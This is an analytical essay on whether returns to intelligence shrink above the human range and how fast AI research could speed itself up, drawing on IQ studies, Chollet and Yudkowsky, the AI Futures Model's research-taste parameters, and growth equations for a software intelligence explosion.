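The return to intelligence can be much smaller than the gap in output between star scientists and ordinary ones. Suppose research output is lognormal, and a scientist at the 99th percentile of output produces ten times as much as the median scientist. Wai and Brown report a correlation of 0.19 between cognitive ability and creative achievement in science, from studies that mostly relied on people's descriptions of their own achievements. If ability had the same correlation with the logarithm of output, a scientist at the 99th percentile of ability would on average produce only 1.5 times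 as much as one of average ability. The true correlation is probably higher, because the studies left out samples of gifted people and their measures were imprecise. But even with a correlation of 0.5, the scientist at the 99th percentile of ability would produce 3.2 times as much, well short of ten.

### Chances of success and amounts of work

Most outcomes in these studies are binary, such as whether a person has at least one patent, a tenured post or a medal. The chance of reaching a high threshold can rise very steeply with IQ even when average output rises linearly. In the table, average output rises by 1.2 units for every 15 IQ points, individuals vary around that average because of luck and other traits, and a success requires 17 units.

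| IQ | Average output | Chance of reaching 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.5% |
| 115 | 11.2 | 1.7% |
| 130 | 12.4 | 4.7% |
| 145 | 13.6 | 10.8% |

Between IQ 100 and IQ 145, output rises by 36 per cent and the chance of success rises about twentyfold. The example assumes that output at each IQ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.75 units. Someone who saw only the chances of success in the right-hand column would conclude that returns to intelligence are steeply superlinear. The Finnish measure also records only whether a man has a patent, so a man with 43 patents and a man with one each count as one inventor.

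In some fields, though, the right-hand column is the better measure. If clearing the bar means a discovery worth another 1,000 units, the average value of a person's work rises eightfold, from about 15 units at IQ 100 to 122 at IQ 145. Whether AI research resembles this case depends on how much of its progress comes from rare breakthroughs. In Second Thoughts, Newman thinks a superintelligent AI researcher might be about three times as productive as a human one if progress comes mostly from a steady series of small successes. If people routinely miss breakthroughs they could have found in data they already have, it might be a thousand times as productive. He does not know which is closer to the truth.

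Careers widen the gaps in output that talent produces, because early success attracts resources. If two young scientists finish their doctorates with five papers and four, the one with five might get the only available professorship, along with a laboratory and several assistants, and ten years later have sixty papers to the other's fifteen. A difference in talent may explain the extra paper, but most of the later gap comes from the laboratory, whose assistants would have written papers for whoever got the job. An AI slightly better than its predecessor would get no such boost unless its developer also gave it more computers, which would leave fewer for other work.

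Competition for a fixed number of places has a similar effect. Mathematicians receive at most four Fields Medals every four years. If every mathematician became twice as productive, they would prove far more theorems but win no more medals, and the winners would still come overwhelmingly from the most able. Posts at the 50 highest-ranked universities are also limited, so tenure there measures how someone compares with their rivals. The number of patents isn't fixed, but only one inventor or team can patent a given invention. Someone who invents something a month before anyone else would have gets all of the credit, but the world gets the invention only a month earlier.

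## Whether returns shrink above the human range

Every sample described so far stops at the most able people alive, so these samples can't rule out that output rises steadily up to IQ 160 and flattens soon after. The AI researcher François Chollet has conjectured something close to this. In March 2026 he objected to treating intelligence as a quantity without limit. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," he wrote, and he compared improving it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower. Once a ball is nearly round, more work on it makes little difference. DragonGod's hard intelligence hypothesis also predicts shrinking returns, but Chollet gives a reason for them.

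### Chollet's arguments

Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a critical blog post, sets out the definition behind the conjecture. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a mind turns experience into knowledge that works in new situations.
2. Any given body of experience has a best possible use, so this efficiency has an upper limit.
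3. Human intelligence is already close to that limit.
4. Machines have other advantages, such as speed, memory and perfect recall, but people can get most of these from tools.
5. Therefore AI can't get far ahead of people with good tools, and further gains in its intelligence will matter less and less.

Some tasks certainly have a limit on how well anyone can do them. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) uses the example of a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time. In the long run, nobody can call more than 73 per cent of its flips correctly. A simple rule from Laplace puts the chance of heads, after M heads and N tails, at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After a couple of hundred flips, this rule predicts almost as well as someone who knew the bias from the start, so a cleverer predictor could do almost no better.

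If a coin's flips alternate strictly between heads and tails, Laplace's rule keeps putting the chance of heads at about 50 per cent, while a person soon spots the pattern and predicts every flip correctly. How close people are to the limit of prediction therefore depends on how many patterns they miss, which nobody can count. People score about 85 per cent on ARC, Chollet's test of learning new puzzles from a few examples. This is evidence that they are good at solving puzzles people invent, but not at finding patterns no person has noticed.

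Towell mainly objects to the premise about tools. People can keep only about seven items in mind at once. A notebook can store 500 variables, but someone using it can still relate only a few at a time, and will miss a pattern that involves all of them. Towell's example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from the interactions of all its parts, something biologists had tried to do for decades.

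Chollet could correctly reply that AlphaFold is a tool that people built and now use, but this weakens the argument for a ceiling. If tools count as part of human intelligence, human intelligence has no obvious upper limit, because the tools keep improving.

Output could also keep growing after efficiency reaches its limit. Suppose people extract 80 per cent of what their experience could teach them. A perfect mind would then be only 1.25 times as efficient, but a thousand copies of an ordinary mind could still get far more done than a single perfect one. Human researchers can use notebooks and databases, but these tools don't let them copy themselves.

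Chollet argued in his 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that intelligence works only as part of a body, an environment and a culture, and that people with exceptional IQs don't have proportionally exceptional achievements. He also argued that self-improving systems, such as science, already exist, and that bottlenecks keep their progress roughly linear.

MIRI replies that differences between people can't set a bound on minds in general, because all humans have nearly the same brain design. It points out that humans have reached the Moon, while the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets. Its other main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself in three days to play Go far better than any human. But it did so by playing vastly more games than a person could, and it could simulate the rules of Go perfectly. AlphaGo Zero's success refutes the idea that human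 performance is a ceiling, but not the claim that people learn efficiently from each game.

Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear, and blames human bureaucracy. He imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but have no faster computers for their experiments, and guesses that progress might speed up only 50-fold. Output would then grow far less than proportionally with thinking speed, with an exponent p of about 0.57, but fifty years of progress would still fit into one.

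### The growth of the human brain

Yudkowsky had already looked for evidence on returns to intelligence in human evolution, in the 2013 paper on cognitive reinvestment. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. A mutation might let it do the same thinking on 19 per cent. If extra thinking were nearly useless, natural selection would then favour a smaller brain, leaving the saved energy for other uses such as the immune system. Instead, brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concludes that improvements in how the brain worked must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

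Yudkowsky also argues that intelligence did not become drastically harder to improve during human evolution. The path from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to modern humans didn't require a hundredfold increase in brain size, and its later stages didn't take ten times as long as the earlier ones. He adds that if returns had shrunk sharply, other species should have nearly caught up with humans, though the leading species might have displaced its closest rivals.

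Brains could have grown even with diminishing returns if the energy to run them became easier to get. Suppose a brain's usefulness rises only with the square root of its size, so that a brain four times as large is twice as useful. Natural selection will enlarge it until the benefit of another gram equals the burden of feeding it. If a richer diet then halves the burden of each gram, the best size quadruples, although the benefit curve hasn't changed. The growth of the brain is therefore evidence that returns had not already fallen to zero, but it doesn't rule out steadily diminishing returns.

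Yudkowsky considers another explanation, that selection for intelligence may have become stronger in each generation as humans' ancestors came to compete more with their brains. Brain size could then have kept growing at a steady pace even if each improvement took more selection than the last. In the terms used here, C would have been rising, but so would the amount of selection.

He answers that improvements can't have become too small, because mutations with tiny benefits rarely spread. A mutation that raises its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a whole population of N individuals, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. With a 3 per cent advantage and 500,000 individuals, the chance is 6 per cent and the time is 875 generations. With a 0.3 per cent advantage, the chance is 0.6 per cent and the time is about 8,750 generations,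 or more than 200,000 years.

This is a good argument that improvements to the brain remained useful for reproduction, but they may have been much less useful for solving problems. If people prefer the cleverest available partner, someone only slightly cleverer than their rivals can have many more children. Yudkowsky acknowledges this would inflate the apparent returns. He also notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, which suggests the benefit of a still larger brain may have levelled off.

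The gap in achievement between humans and chimpanzees is harder still to interpret, because humans are also more numerous and can pass on what they learn. Some of the gap may come from a one-time gain, the ability to accumulate knowledge through language, which a more intelligent successor couldn't repeat. Yudkowsky counters that human communication is still very inefficient compared with what copies of an AI could manage.

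### Thorstad's reasons for expecting slower growth

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that the intelligence of AI systems will grow explosively through many orders of magnitude. The most general is that such a strong claim needs unusually strong evidence. For example, a 1960 model fitted a curve to world population growth and projected that the population would become infinite by 2026. More recent projections level off at around 11 billion.

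The best reply is that rapid progress doesn't have to last that long to matter. *Rebooting the singularity*, a draft paper defending the singularity hypothesis against such criticisms, defines the singularity more modestly, as a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. Growth could meet that definition and still stop well short of the many orders of magnitude Thorstad has in mind.

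Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas get harder to find, because researchers find the easiest ones first and no new ones replace them. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s, although stricter approval rules may account for part of the fall. Thorstad adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement.

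This is evidence about the cost function, C, but gains in output compound too. If each cycle makes the next 5 per cent harder, then after fifty cycles the work is about 11 times as hard. If each cycle also makes the AI 10 per cent more productive, the AI is by then 117 times as productive, so a cycle takes about a tenth as long as it did at the start. Thorstad recognises that many models of an intelligence explosion include diminishing returns, so the dispute is about how quickly returns diminish.

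Two of the other reasons are that slow parts of the process, such as building chip factories, could hold up the rest, and that physics sets limits. The transistors in the best chips, for instance, are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Yudkowsky replies to the first that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them. He replies to the second that a limit can be very high. A supernova isn't infinitely hot, for example, but it is hot enough to kill anyone nearby. Neither reply shows that an AI would get around the bottlenecks within days or months.

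Thorstad's remaining reason is that chess and Go ratings have risen only linearly with exponential growth in computing power. But a gain that looks small on one scale can be very valuable on another.

### Accuracy and the length of a plan

Suppose an AI system's accuracy rises from 90 per cent to 99 per cent and then to 99.9 per cent. Each improvement cuts its errors tenfold. If a correct answer is worth £100 and a wrong one is worth nothing, the first improvement raises the average value of an answer from £90 to £99, and the second raises it to only £99.90.

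Now suppose the system has to carry out a plan that fails at the first error. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes a plan of n steps with probability pⁿ. The longest plan it has at least an even chance of completing has

ln(0.5)/ln(p)

steps, rounded down.

| Accuracy per step | Average value of one £100 answer | Longest plan with an even chance | Chance of completing 100 steps |
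|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | £90.00 | 6 steps | 0.003% |
| 99% | £99.00 | 68 steps | 37% |
| 99.9% | £99.90 | 692 steps | 90% |
| 99.99% | £99.99 | 6,931 steps | 99% |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate per step allows a plan about ten times as long. If we measure intelligence by the number of such cuts, its returns are sublinear for accuracy on a single question but steeply superlinear for the length of plan that can be completed. For a plan fixed at 100 steps, the gains are large at first and then shrink, because the chance of success can't exceed 100 per cent.

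The example covers only output, not the work needed to reduce errors further. If research output is proportional to the length of the longest plan, but each tenfold cut in errors takes ten times as much work as the one before, the two effects cancel and the cuts come at a steady pace, with no explosion.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests of short tasks understate progress in AI. They gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. All except the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time, but larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. Measuring only single-step accuracy would have hidden most of that difference.

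The formula assumes constant accuracy, but in the experiment, the accuracy of models that answered without reasoning first fell as the task went on. Even the best model's chance of a perfect record dropped below 50 per cent within 15 turns. With a constant 99 per cent accuracy, it would have stayed above 50 per cent for 68 turns. Accuracy fell partly because models that saw their own earlier mistakes made more of them. When the researchers planted errors in the record of previous turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem.

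Researchers disagree about whether failures on more realistic tasks become more or less likely as the work goes on. Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that AI agents have a constant failure rate for each minute the task would take a human. He later withdrew this idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that the failure rate falls.

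Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't settle the question. Suppose an AI has a 1 per cent chance of failing at each step of half the tasks, and a 10 per cent chance at each step of the other half. The average failure rate per step starts at 5.5 per cent. It falls to about 3.5 per cent after ten steps, although no task gets easier, because most attempts at the hard tasks have failed and dropped out of the average.

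In Zhao's experiments, asking two models for twice as many steps made them less accurate on the same opening steps. If this also happens in longer projects, a tenfold cut in errors on short tasks will allow plans less than ten times as long.

A plan can also survive an error if someone catches it. Suppose a reliable checker tests every step, and a system with 90 per cent accuracy can make up to three independent attempts at each. It then gets 99.9 per cent of steps right and makes only 11 per cent more attempts than it would by trying each step once. The system can now complete plans of almost 700 steps without becoming more intelligent. A very accurate mind therefore has the biggest advantage on long tasks whose errors are hard to detect.

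### Mathematics and forecasting

Errors in mathematics are unusually easy to detect because a computer can check a fully written-out proof. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a transformation built from polynomials can be undone by another, which had been open for 87 years. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, turned to AI for help understanding the solution.

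Mathematicians had not settled the conjecture in all that time, even with computers. Its disproof is therefore strong evidence that people with their earlier tools were not close to the limit of what is possible in mathematics.

The disproof can't show whether returns to intelligence shrink above the human range. That would require comparing minds at two or more levels above that range, with the same resources. More computing power and more attempts also contribute to results like this. If a system has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a proof on each attempt, 5,000 independent attempts give it a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one, and a proof checker can discard the failures.

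More attempts can't fully substitute for intelligence, though. If each attempt has a one-in-a-trillion chance of solving a problem, 5,000 attempts will almost certainly fail. Raising the chance to one in 1,000 would make the problem solvable within that many attempts, while raising it further to one in ten would only reduce the number of attempts needed. A fairer test of returns would give successive AI models the same computing power and the same open problems, then count how many each one solved.

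Forecasting seems to fit Chollet's conjecture better. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many real-world events are partly random, so some error is unavoidable, and that people already forecast nearly as well as this randomness allows. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections.

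A tie between the best AI systems and the best human forecasters could mean that both had reached a ceiling, or that AI was overtaking people and would be level with them for only a few months. A large and lasting lead for AI on the same questions would be evidence against such a ceiling. Even then, a pooled forecast is more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it, so a comparison between teams couldn't isolate the intelligence of any one system.

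There are good reasons to expect a limit to forecasting accuracy. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, given everything that anyone could know. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 60 per cent scores 0.22 on average, and a perfect forecaster, who says 70 per cent, scores 0.21. In chaotic systems, even much better information may help only a little. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measurements ten times as precise extend the useful forecast by less than a week.

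AI research resembles both fields in part. A program either passes a test or doesn't, but predicting which large experiment will succeed is more like forecasting. Even in forecasting, a small improvement in the score can be worth a lot to someone who makes many decisions. Suppose a betting market puts the chance of each of 100 independent events at 60 per cent. A forecaster who agrees with the market has no reason to bet. If another forecaster knows that the chance is really 70 per cent, stakes a quarter of their money on each event in turn and wins 70 of the bets, they end up with almost nine times what they started with.

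## The value of better research judgement in the AI Futures Model

An AI company can run only a limited number of large experiments a year, because each one ties up expensive chips. Its progress therefore depends partly on how well its researchers choose experiments and learn from the results. AI researchers call this skill research taste. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring taste in language models, describes it as a multiplier on computing power, since someone who picks the right experiments gets more insight from the same chips.

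The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses differences in research taste among human researchers to forecast takeoff speed. In the model, AI first automates all of a company's coding, a milestone called the automated coder. It then matches the taste of the best human researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary, and finally becomes superintelligent. The forecasters expect better taste to drive the last stage, because faster coding helps less and less once the company has no spare chips for more experiments.

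The AI Futures Model has an output function and a cost function. Research taste determines how much research an AI gets done, and two other quantities determine how hard it is to improve taste further. Data support some of the values, and the forecasters call the rest intuitive guesses.

### From human researchers to AI

The median researcher has a taste of 1, and someone with a taste of 2 gets twice as much value from each experiment. The model assumes that taste is lognormal, like the scientific output that Shockley measured. It puts the researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations (SDs) above the median, at 3.7. Each SD therefore multiplies taste by

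3.7^(1/3.1) ≈ 1.53.

If we scored taste like IQ, with 15 points to an SD, each point would add about 2.9 per cent.

With these numbers, the average research taste in a company is about 1.09, slightly above the median because the best researchers pull it up. Replacing everyone with someone as good as the 99.9th-percentile researcher would make the company's experiments 3.4 times as valuable. Bigger gains require extending the curve beyond any human researcher. At nine SDs above the median, an AI would get roughly 50 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher does. The model has a milestone at about this level, an AI researcher whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median.

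An AI's position on the scale rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of SDs. Each SD multiplies taste by the same factor, which makes taste a power of effective compute, E:

taste ∝ E^m,

where m is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles once.

The model also sets upper limits on taste. These limits hardly matter around the human range, but further up they keep taste below the exponential curve. An example from Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) suggests why some limit is likely. Suppose a company can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gets insights from two of them and a superstar from three. Nobody can get insights from more than ten, which is only five times the very good researcher's total. A fiftyfold gain would require much more insight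 from each successful experiment, as well as more successes.

### Runaway growth from taste alone

To see when better taste could sustain an intelligence explosion by itself, hold the number of chips and the speed of coding constant. Effective compute then grows only through software efficiency, S. In the model, S grows at the rate

dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β) × taste,

where β measures how quickly research gets harder as software improves. If β were zero, a constant research effort would double S at regular intervals. With a positive β, each doubling takes 2^β times as much research as the one before.

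Since taste is proportional to S^m, the equation becomes

dS/dt ∝ S^(1+m−β).

Growth is exponential if m equals β. If m is larger, growth is faster than exponential, and each doubling takes less time than the last. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity. If m is smaller than β, research difficulty grows faster than taste improves, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

The median values in December 2025 were m = 0.248 and β = 0.315, so the typical case does not meet the condition. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 5 per cent longer than the one before. The slowdown is larger for taste, at 20 per cent per doubling, because taste doubles only about once for every four doublings of software efficiency.

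Whether returns to intelligence are superlinear here depends on the scale. Doubling effective compute raises research output by only 19 per cent, so output is strongly sublinear on that scale, with an exponent p of about 0.25. It would still be sublinear in a simulation with m = 0.5, which easily satisfies the condition. Measured in SDs of taste, however, output grows exponentially and so is superlinear. With the median values, progress still slows down because each SD multiplies research productivity by 1.53 but multiplies the work needed to gain the next SD by 1.71. Each SD therefore takes 12 per cent longer to gain than the one before.

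The condition is also a poor guide to how fast taste improves. Suppose the first doubling of taste takes six months and we ignore the upper limits. If each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last, five doublings, or a 32-fold gain, take 3.7 years. If each takes 30 per cent less time than the last, as in the forecasters' earlier model for *AI 2027*, five doublings take 1.4 years. But if the first doubling takes one month, the same gain takes only about seven and a half months, even when each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last.

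### What the simulations show

The forecasters don't know the right values, so they run the model many times, drawing from ranges they consider plausible. With forecaster Eli Lifland's ranges, 38 per cent of simulations meet the condition for a taste-only singularity. In 17 per cent, the doublings shorten at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model. These percentages are calculated from taste alone, without its upper limits, so they are not probabilities of a hard takeoff.

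The full simulations also include growth in computing power and further improvements in coding. In the median simulation, superintelligence arrives five years after the automated coder. This median seems to cover all the simulations, including those with a taste-only singularity. The AI Futures Project gives a 26 per cent chance that the interval is under a year and a 43 per cent chance that it is under three years, which fits an overall median of five.

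The 26 per cent figure is the closest to an estimate for a hard takeoff, but the period it covers starts when AI can do all the coding, and its taste may still be below that of the best researchers then. Some simulations go from matching the best human researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, the explosion stalls until the company gets more chips.

Lifland's own forecast is faster than his simulations. He gives a 30 per cent chance of under a year and a 60 per cent chance of under three years, with a median of about two years. His main reason is that the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip manufacturing and the wider economy. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, has a median of about a year and a half.

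Later updates have changed the estimates without settling whether taste alone is enough. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the expected date of the automated coder forward by about a year and a half, but barely changed the takeoff part of the model. A second update later in 2026 raised Lifland's estimates of how fast AI taste improves and how far the best researchers exceed the median. It also included the first estimates by Brendan Halstead.

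The table shows what these estimates imply for taste alone if β stays at 0.315. The slope is the number of SDs an AI gains from a given proportional increase in effective compute, so m is proportional to the slope. The values of m and the changes in doubling time are calculated from the forecasters' median estimates.

| Forecaster | Taste slope | Top researcher relative to median | m | Time for each doubling of taste |
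|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 20% longer than the last |
| Lifland, 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 11% shorter |

Three people using the same model thus disagree about whether the condition is met, even though their inputs differ by less than a third. The 2026 update also made very fast takeoffs less likely, because the revised simulations include the delay before a better training method improves an AI's own taste. The company must first train a new model with that method. This is similar to Ord's point about generation times.

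### Evidence for the exponential curve

The forecasters' direct evidence that each SD multiplies taste by the same factor is a survey of 12 people. The forecasters used the answers to compare the gain per SD between the 90th percentile and the top with the gain per SD between the median and the top, which should be equal if taste is exponential in SDs. The median ratio between the two was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if the best of 100. One forecaster advised taking this "with a huge grain of salt".

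Suppose taste instead rose in a straight line from 1 at the median to 3.7 at the 99.9th percentile. A researcher at the 90th percentile would have a taste of 2.1, compared with 1.7 on the exponential curve. Twelve people's impressions are hardly precise enough to distinguish the two. But nine SDs above the median, the straight line gives a taste of about 9 and the exponential curve about 45.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who studied the model with its developers, questioned this extrapolation, writing that he had "no idea" whether someone nine SDs above the median could find research ideas 50 times as good. If research taste follows a bell curve, such a person would be rarer than one in a quintillion. As with IQ, ranking people can't determine how to space a scale above the most able person, so the forecasters are assuming both the spacing and the value of each step.

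Kwa also questioned how the model combines researchers' taste within the human range. The model has AI replace the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, then averages over everyone who remains. But a company's best researchers often set the direction for the others. If one person with a taste of 3.7 chooses the experiments for a team of 100, the team's taste may be closer to 3.7 than to the average. AI might then add little until its taste surpassed that person's, after which every experiment would benefit at once.

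Kwa suggests that coding and taste could be two ends of one spectrum, from small tasks to large ones, rather than separate skills. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) therefore doesn't distinguish between them.

A commenter on the model argued that researchers acquire taste by watching experiments succeed and fail, and that some of what they learn goes out of date as the field moves on. Someone who spent years learning which changes help small models may have poor instincts about much larger ones. If taste goes out of date quickly, an AI has to keep running experiments just to maintain it, so the shortage of chips limits the AI's taste as well as the number of experiments it can run. Reading every textbook and interviewing every expert would give the AI a good start but wouldn't keep its taste up to date.

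How fast AI gains research taste is as uncertain as the value of each SD. The forecasters estimated it from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on various other measures. Lifland raised his estimates after seeing early results from a then-unpublished evaluation by the research group P-Zero. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste in those results, on tasks where the right answer can be checked.

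A benchmark without checkable answers gave a very different result. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, asked AI models to predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. It estimates that other experts get 77 per cent of the 92 comparisons right. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, got 60 per cent right, and Opus 5 did about as well as guessing.

The two tests may measure different skills. In *TASTE*, a model scores well by agreeing with researchers, and nobody ran the proposed experiments to see which were worth doing. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their preferences matched those of colleagues only 53 per cent of the time. The result is weak evidence that AI chooses experiments badly, but it suggests that progress on checkable tasks may not carry over to the rest of research.

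### Converting ability into extra researchers

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden express ability as a number of extra researchers. Davidson gives an example. Suppose progress becomes 1.5 times as fast if every researcher's ability rises by one SD, or if the number of researchers triples. If every further SD has the same effect, a rise of nine SDs is equivalent to having 3⁹, or about 20,000, times as many researchers, and makes progress 1.5⁹, or about 38, times as fast.

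One reader objected that a far more capable AI might be able to do in a month what no number of ordinary researchers could. A model of research by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, which Epoch AI describes, shows how this could happen. In the model, researchers look for ideas independently, and each additional researcher finds a fixed share of the ideas still undiscovered. Suppose 100 ideas are within reach of people of average ability, and each researcher finds a tenth of what remains. Ten researchers find 65 ideas and twenty find 88, but even a million can't find more than 100. A mind with 150 ideas within reach can find some that no number of these researchers can.

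Davidson accepts that thousands of average people might never match one genius, but the method requires only that the first SD is worth a 1.5-fold speed-up and that each later SD is worth the same. He says the method relies on two unrealistic assumptions, that ability is equivalent to extra researchers and that extra researchers keep helping without limit, and he hopes these roughly cancel.

This is a good answer to the objection, but it also means that the headcount hardly affects the result. The 1.5-fold gain in speed from an SD is converted into a tripling of staff and then back into a 1.5-fold gain in speed. If an SD were equivalent to ten times as many researchers instead of three times as many, but still made progress 1.5 times as fast, nine SDs would give the same 38-fold gain. Davidson and Houlden therefore depend on the same extrapolation as the AI Futures Model, and Davidson's illustrative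 1.5 is almost identical to the model's 1.53.

The same reader gave a reason to expect larger returns above the human range than within it. People have already found most of the ideas that are easy for people, but an AI more capable than anyone before it might find many that are easy for it and were nearly impossible for everyone else. Davidson found this plausible and suggested comparing the best researcher with the tenth best, since the best should already have some of this advantage. The next AI would have it too if each level of ability brought plenty of new ideas within reach.

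### What superstar pay measures

Pay might seem like firmer evidence than surveys about how much the best researchers add. According to Epoch AI, star researchers at leading AI companies earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, who earn about a million dollars a year, and perhaps over a hundred times as much as an average researcher with a new PhD.

If a tenfold gap in pay meant a tenfold gap in taste over 3.1 SDs, each SD would multiply taste by 2.1 instead of 1.53. With Lifland's other values from December 2025, m would rise from 0.25 to 0.44, and better taste alone would be enough for runaway growth. A ratio of 5.3 between the top researcher's taste and the median researcher's, instead of 3.7, would already raise m to β.

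Epoch AI argues that much of the gap could exist even if superstars were only slightly better. The economist Sherwin Rosen showed that small differences in ability can produce large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a big market and more people can't make up for lower quality. Both conditions hold in AI, because one improvement to a model can reach hundreds of millions of users, and chips are too scarce for a company to run several good experiments in place of one excellent one.

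Suppose a company's researcher chooses experiments that use $1 billion of computing a year, and gets 5 per cent more value from them than the next best candidate would. Hiring that researcher instead of the other candidate gains the company about $50 million a year. At a university with a computing budget of $1 million, the same 5 per cent is worth $50,000. The researcher is equally skilled in both places, but the gain is a thousand times larger at the company because it spends a thousand times more on computing.

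Pay reflects other things too. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, but copying that knowledge would help an AI company only once. Many top researchers also manage teams, and companies that believe they are in a race may pay heavily for a small improvement in their chances. So pay is poor evidence of how much more research a better mind would do with the same computers, which is what the output function requires.

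### The computing cost of a standard deviation

We also need to know how much more effective compute an AI needs to gain one SD. A post on an online forum for AI research estimates this for IQ. AI models' success rate on a typical benchmark rises from 10 to 90 per cent over about a tenfold increase in effective compute. People's success rate on a typical IQ test question makes the same rise over about 50 IQ points. If the two curves describe the same thing, 50 IQ points correspond to about a tenfold increase in effective compute. The human range of 45 points either side of the mean would then span about a factor of 100 in effective compute.

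That is six SDs for a factor of 100, or three for a factor of ten. If each also multiplied research taste by 1.53, ten times the effective compute would make research about 3.5 times as productive, and

m = log(3.5)/log(10) ≈ 0.55.

This is well above the AI Futures Model's β of 0.315, so it implies runaway growth from taste alone. But both inputs are weakly supported. Test makers and benchmark designers choose how widely to spread the difficulty of their questions, which affects how gradual each rise in scores looks. The post's range of 25 to 100 IQ points per tenfold increase would put m between 0.31 and 1.22. The value of each SD of taste is largely a judgement call. An SD of taste among AI researchers also differs from an SD of IQ in the whole population, and nobody has shown that an AI gains both at the same rate.

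The next table compares this illustration with other estimates of how much a tenfold increase in effective compute speeds up research through greater ability. Davidson calculated the second figure from a survey of researchers at AI companies and a separate estimate of the gap in effective compute between weaker and stronger experts. He was worried that it fell far below the fourfold gain implied by his own median assumptions.

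| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up from ten times the effective compute | m |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's medians, December 2025 | 1.8 | 0.25 |
| Davidson's calculation from the survey | 2.2 | 0.34 |
| IQ estimate combined with the value of taste | 3.5 | 0.55 |
| Davidson's median assumptions | 4 | 0.60 |

The forum post also reports scores from a project that gives AI models IQ tests whose questions are unlikely to have been in their training data. The scores rose by about 15 to 20 points a year between early 2024 and mid-2026, while effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year. The same taste figure then gives an m of 0.18 to 0.24, slightly below the AI Futures Model's median. The author thinks these scores understate progress, because AI models are very good at some kinds of question and poor at others, which makes their scores rise more slowly through the human range.

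Even a correct figure for the human range might not hold above it. The post estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute requires more than three times as much training data. Developers can use what people have already written to reach human level, but to go further they need new material of higher quality than people produce. Getting it may require real experiments, except in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. If so, gaining an SD would take more work above the human range than within it, and m would fall.

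## Whether each gain in AI software pays for the next

If better software halves the computing an AI system needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it, and all of them can work on the next improvement. This loop can continue without any copy getting smarter. Economists who study it therefore measure software efficiency, A, instead of IQ. A is the amount of useful work a system does with a given amount of computing. They ask whether each gain in A adds enough research labour to offset the difficulty of finding the next one. If it does, AI progress keeps accelerating even when the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. They call this a software intelligence explosion.

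Measuring efficiency avoids one of the problems with IQ, having to guess how far apart two levels are. Doubling A means the same chips can run twice as many copies of the AI.

### The Jones equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for growth in the productivity of a whole economy, and later researchers applied it to software:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent λ reflects how much researchers lose by working in parallel, since they often duplicate each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ is 0.6. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of δ L^λ A^(−β), so if β is positive, the same team makes smaller percentage gains as the software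 improves.

Now suppose AI does all the research. With a fixed amount of computing K, the amount of AI labour is K × A. Putting this in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ K^λ A^(1+λ−β).

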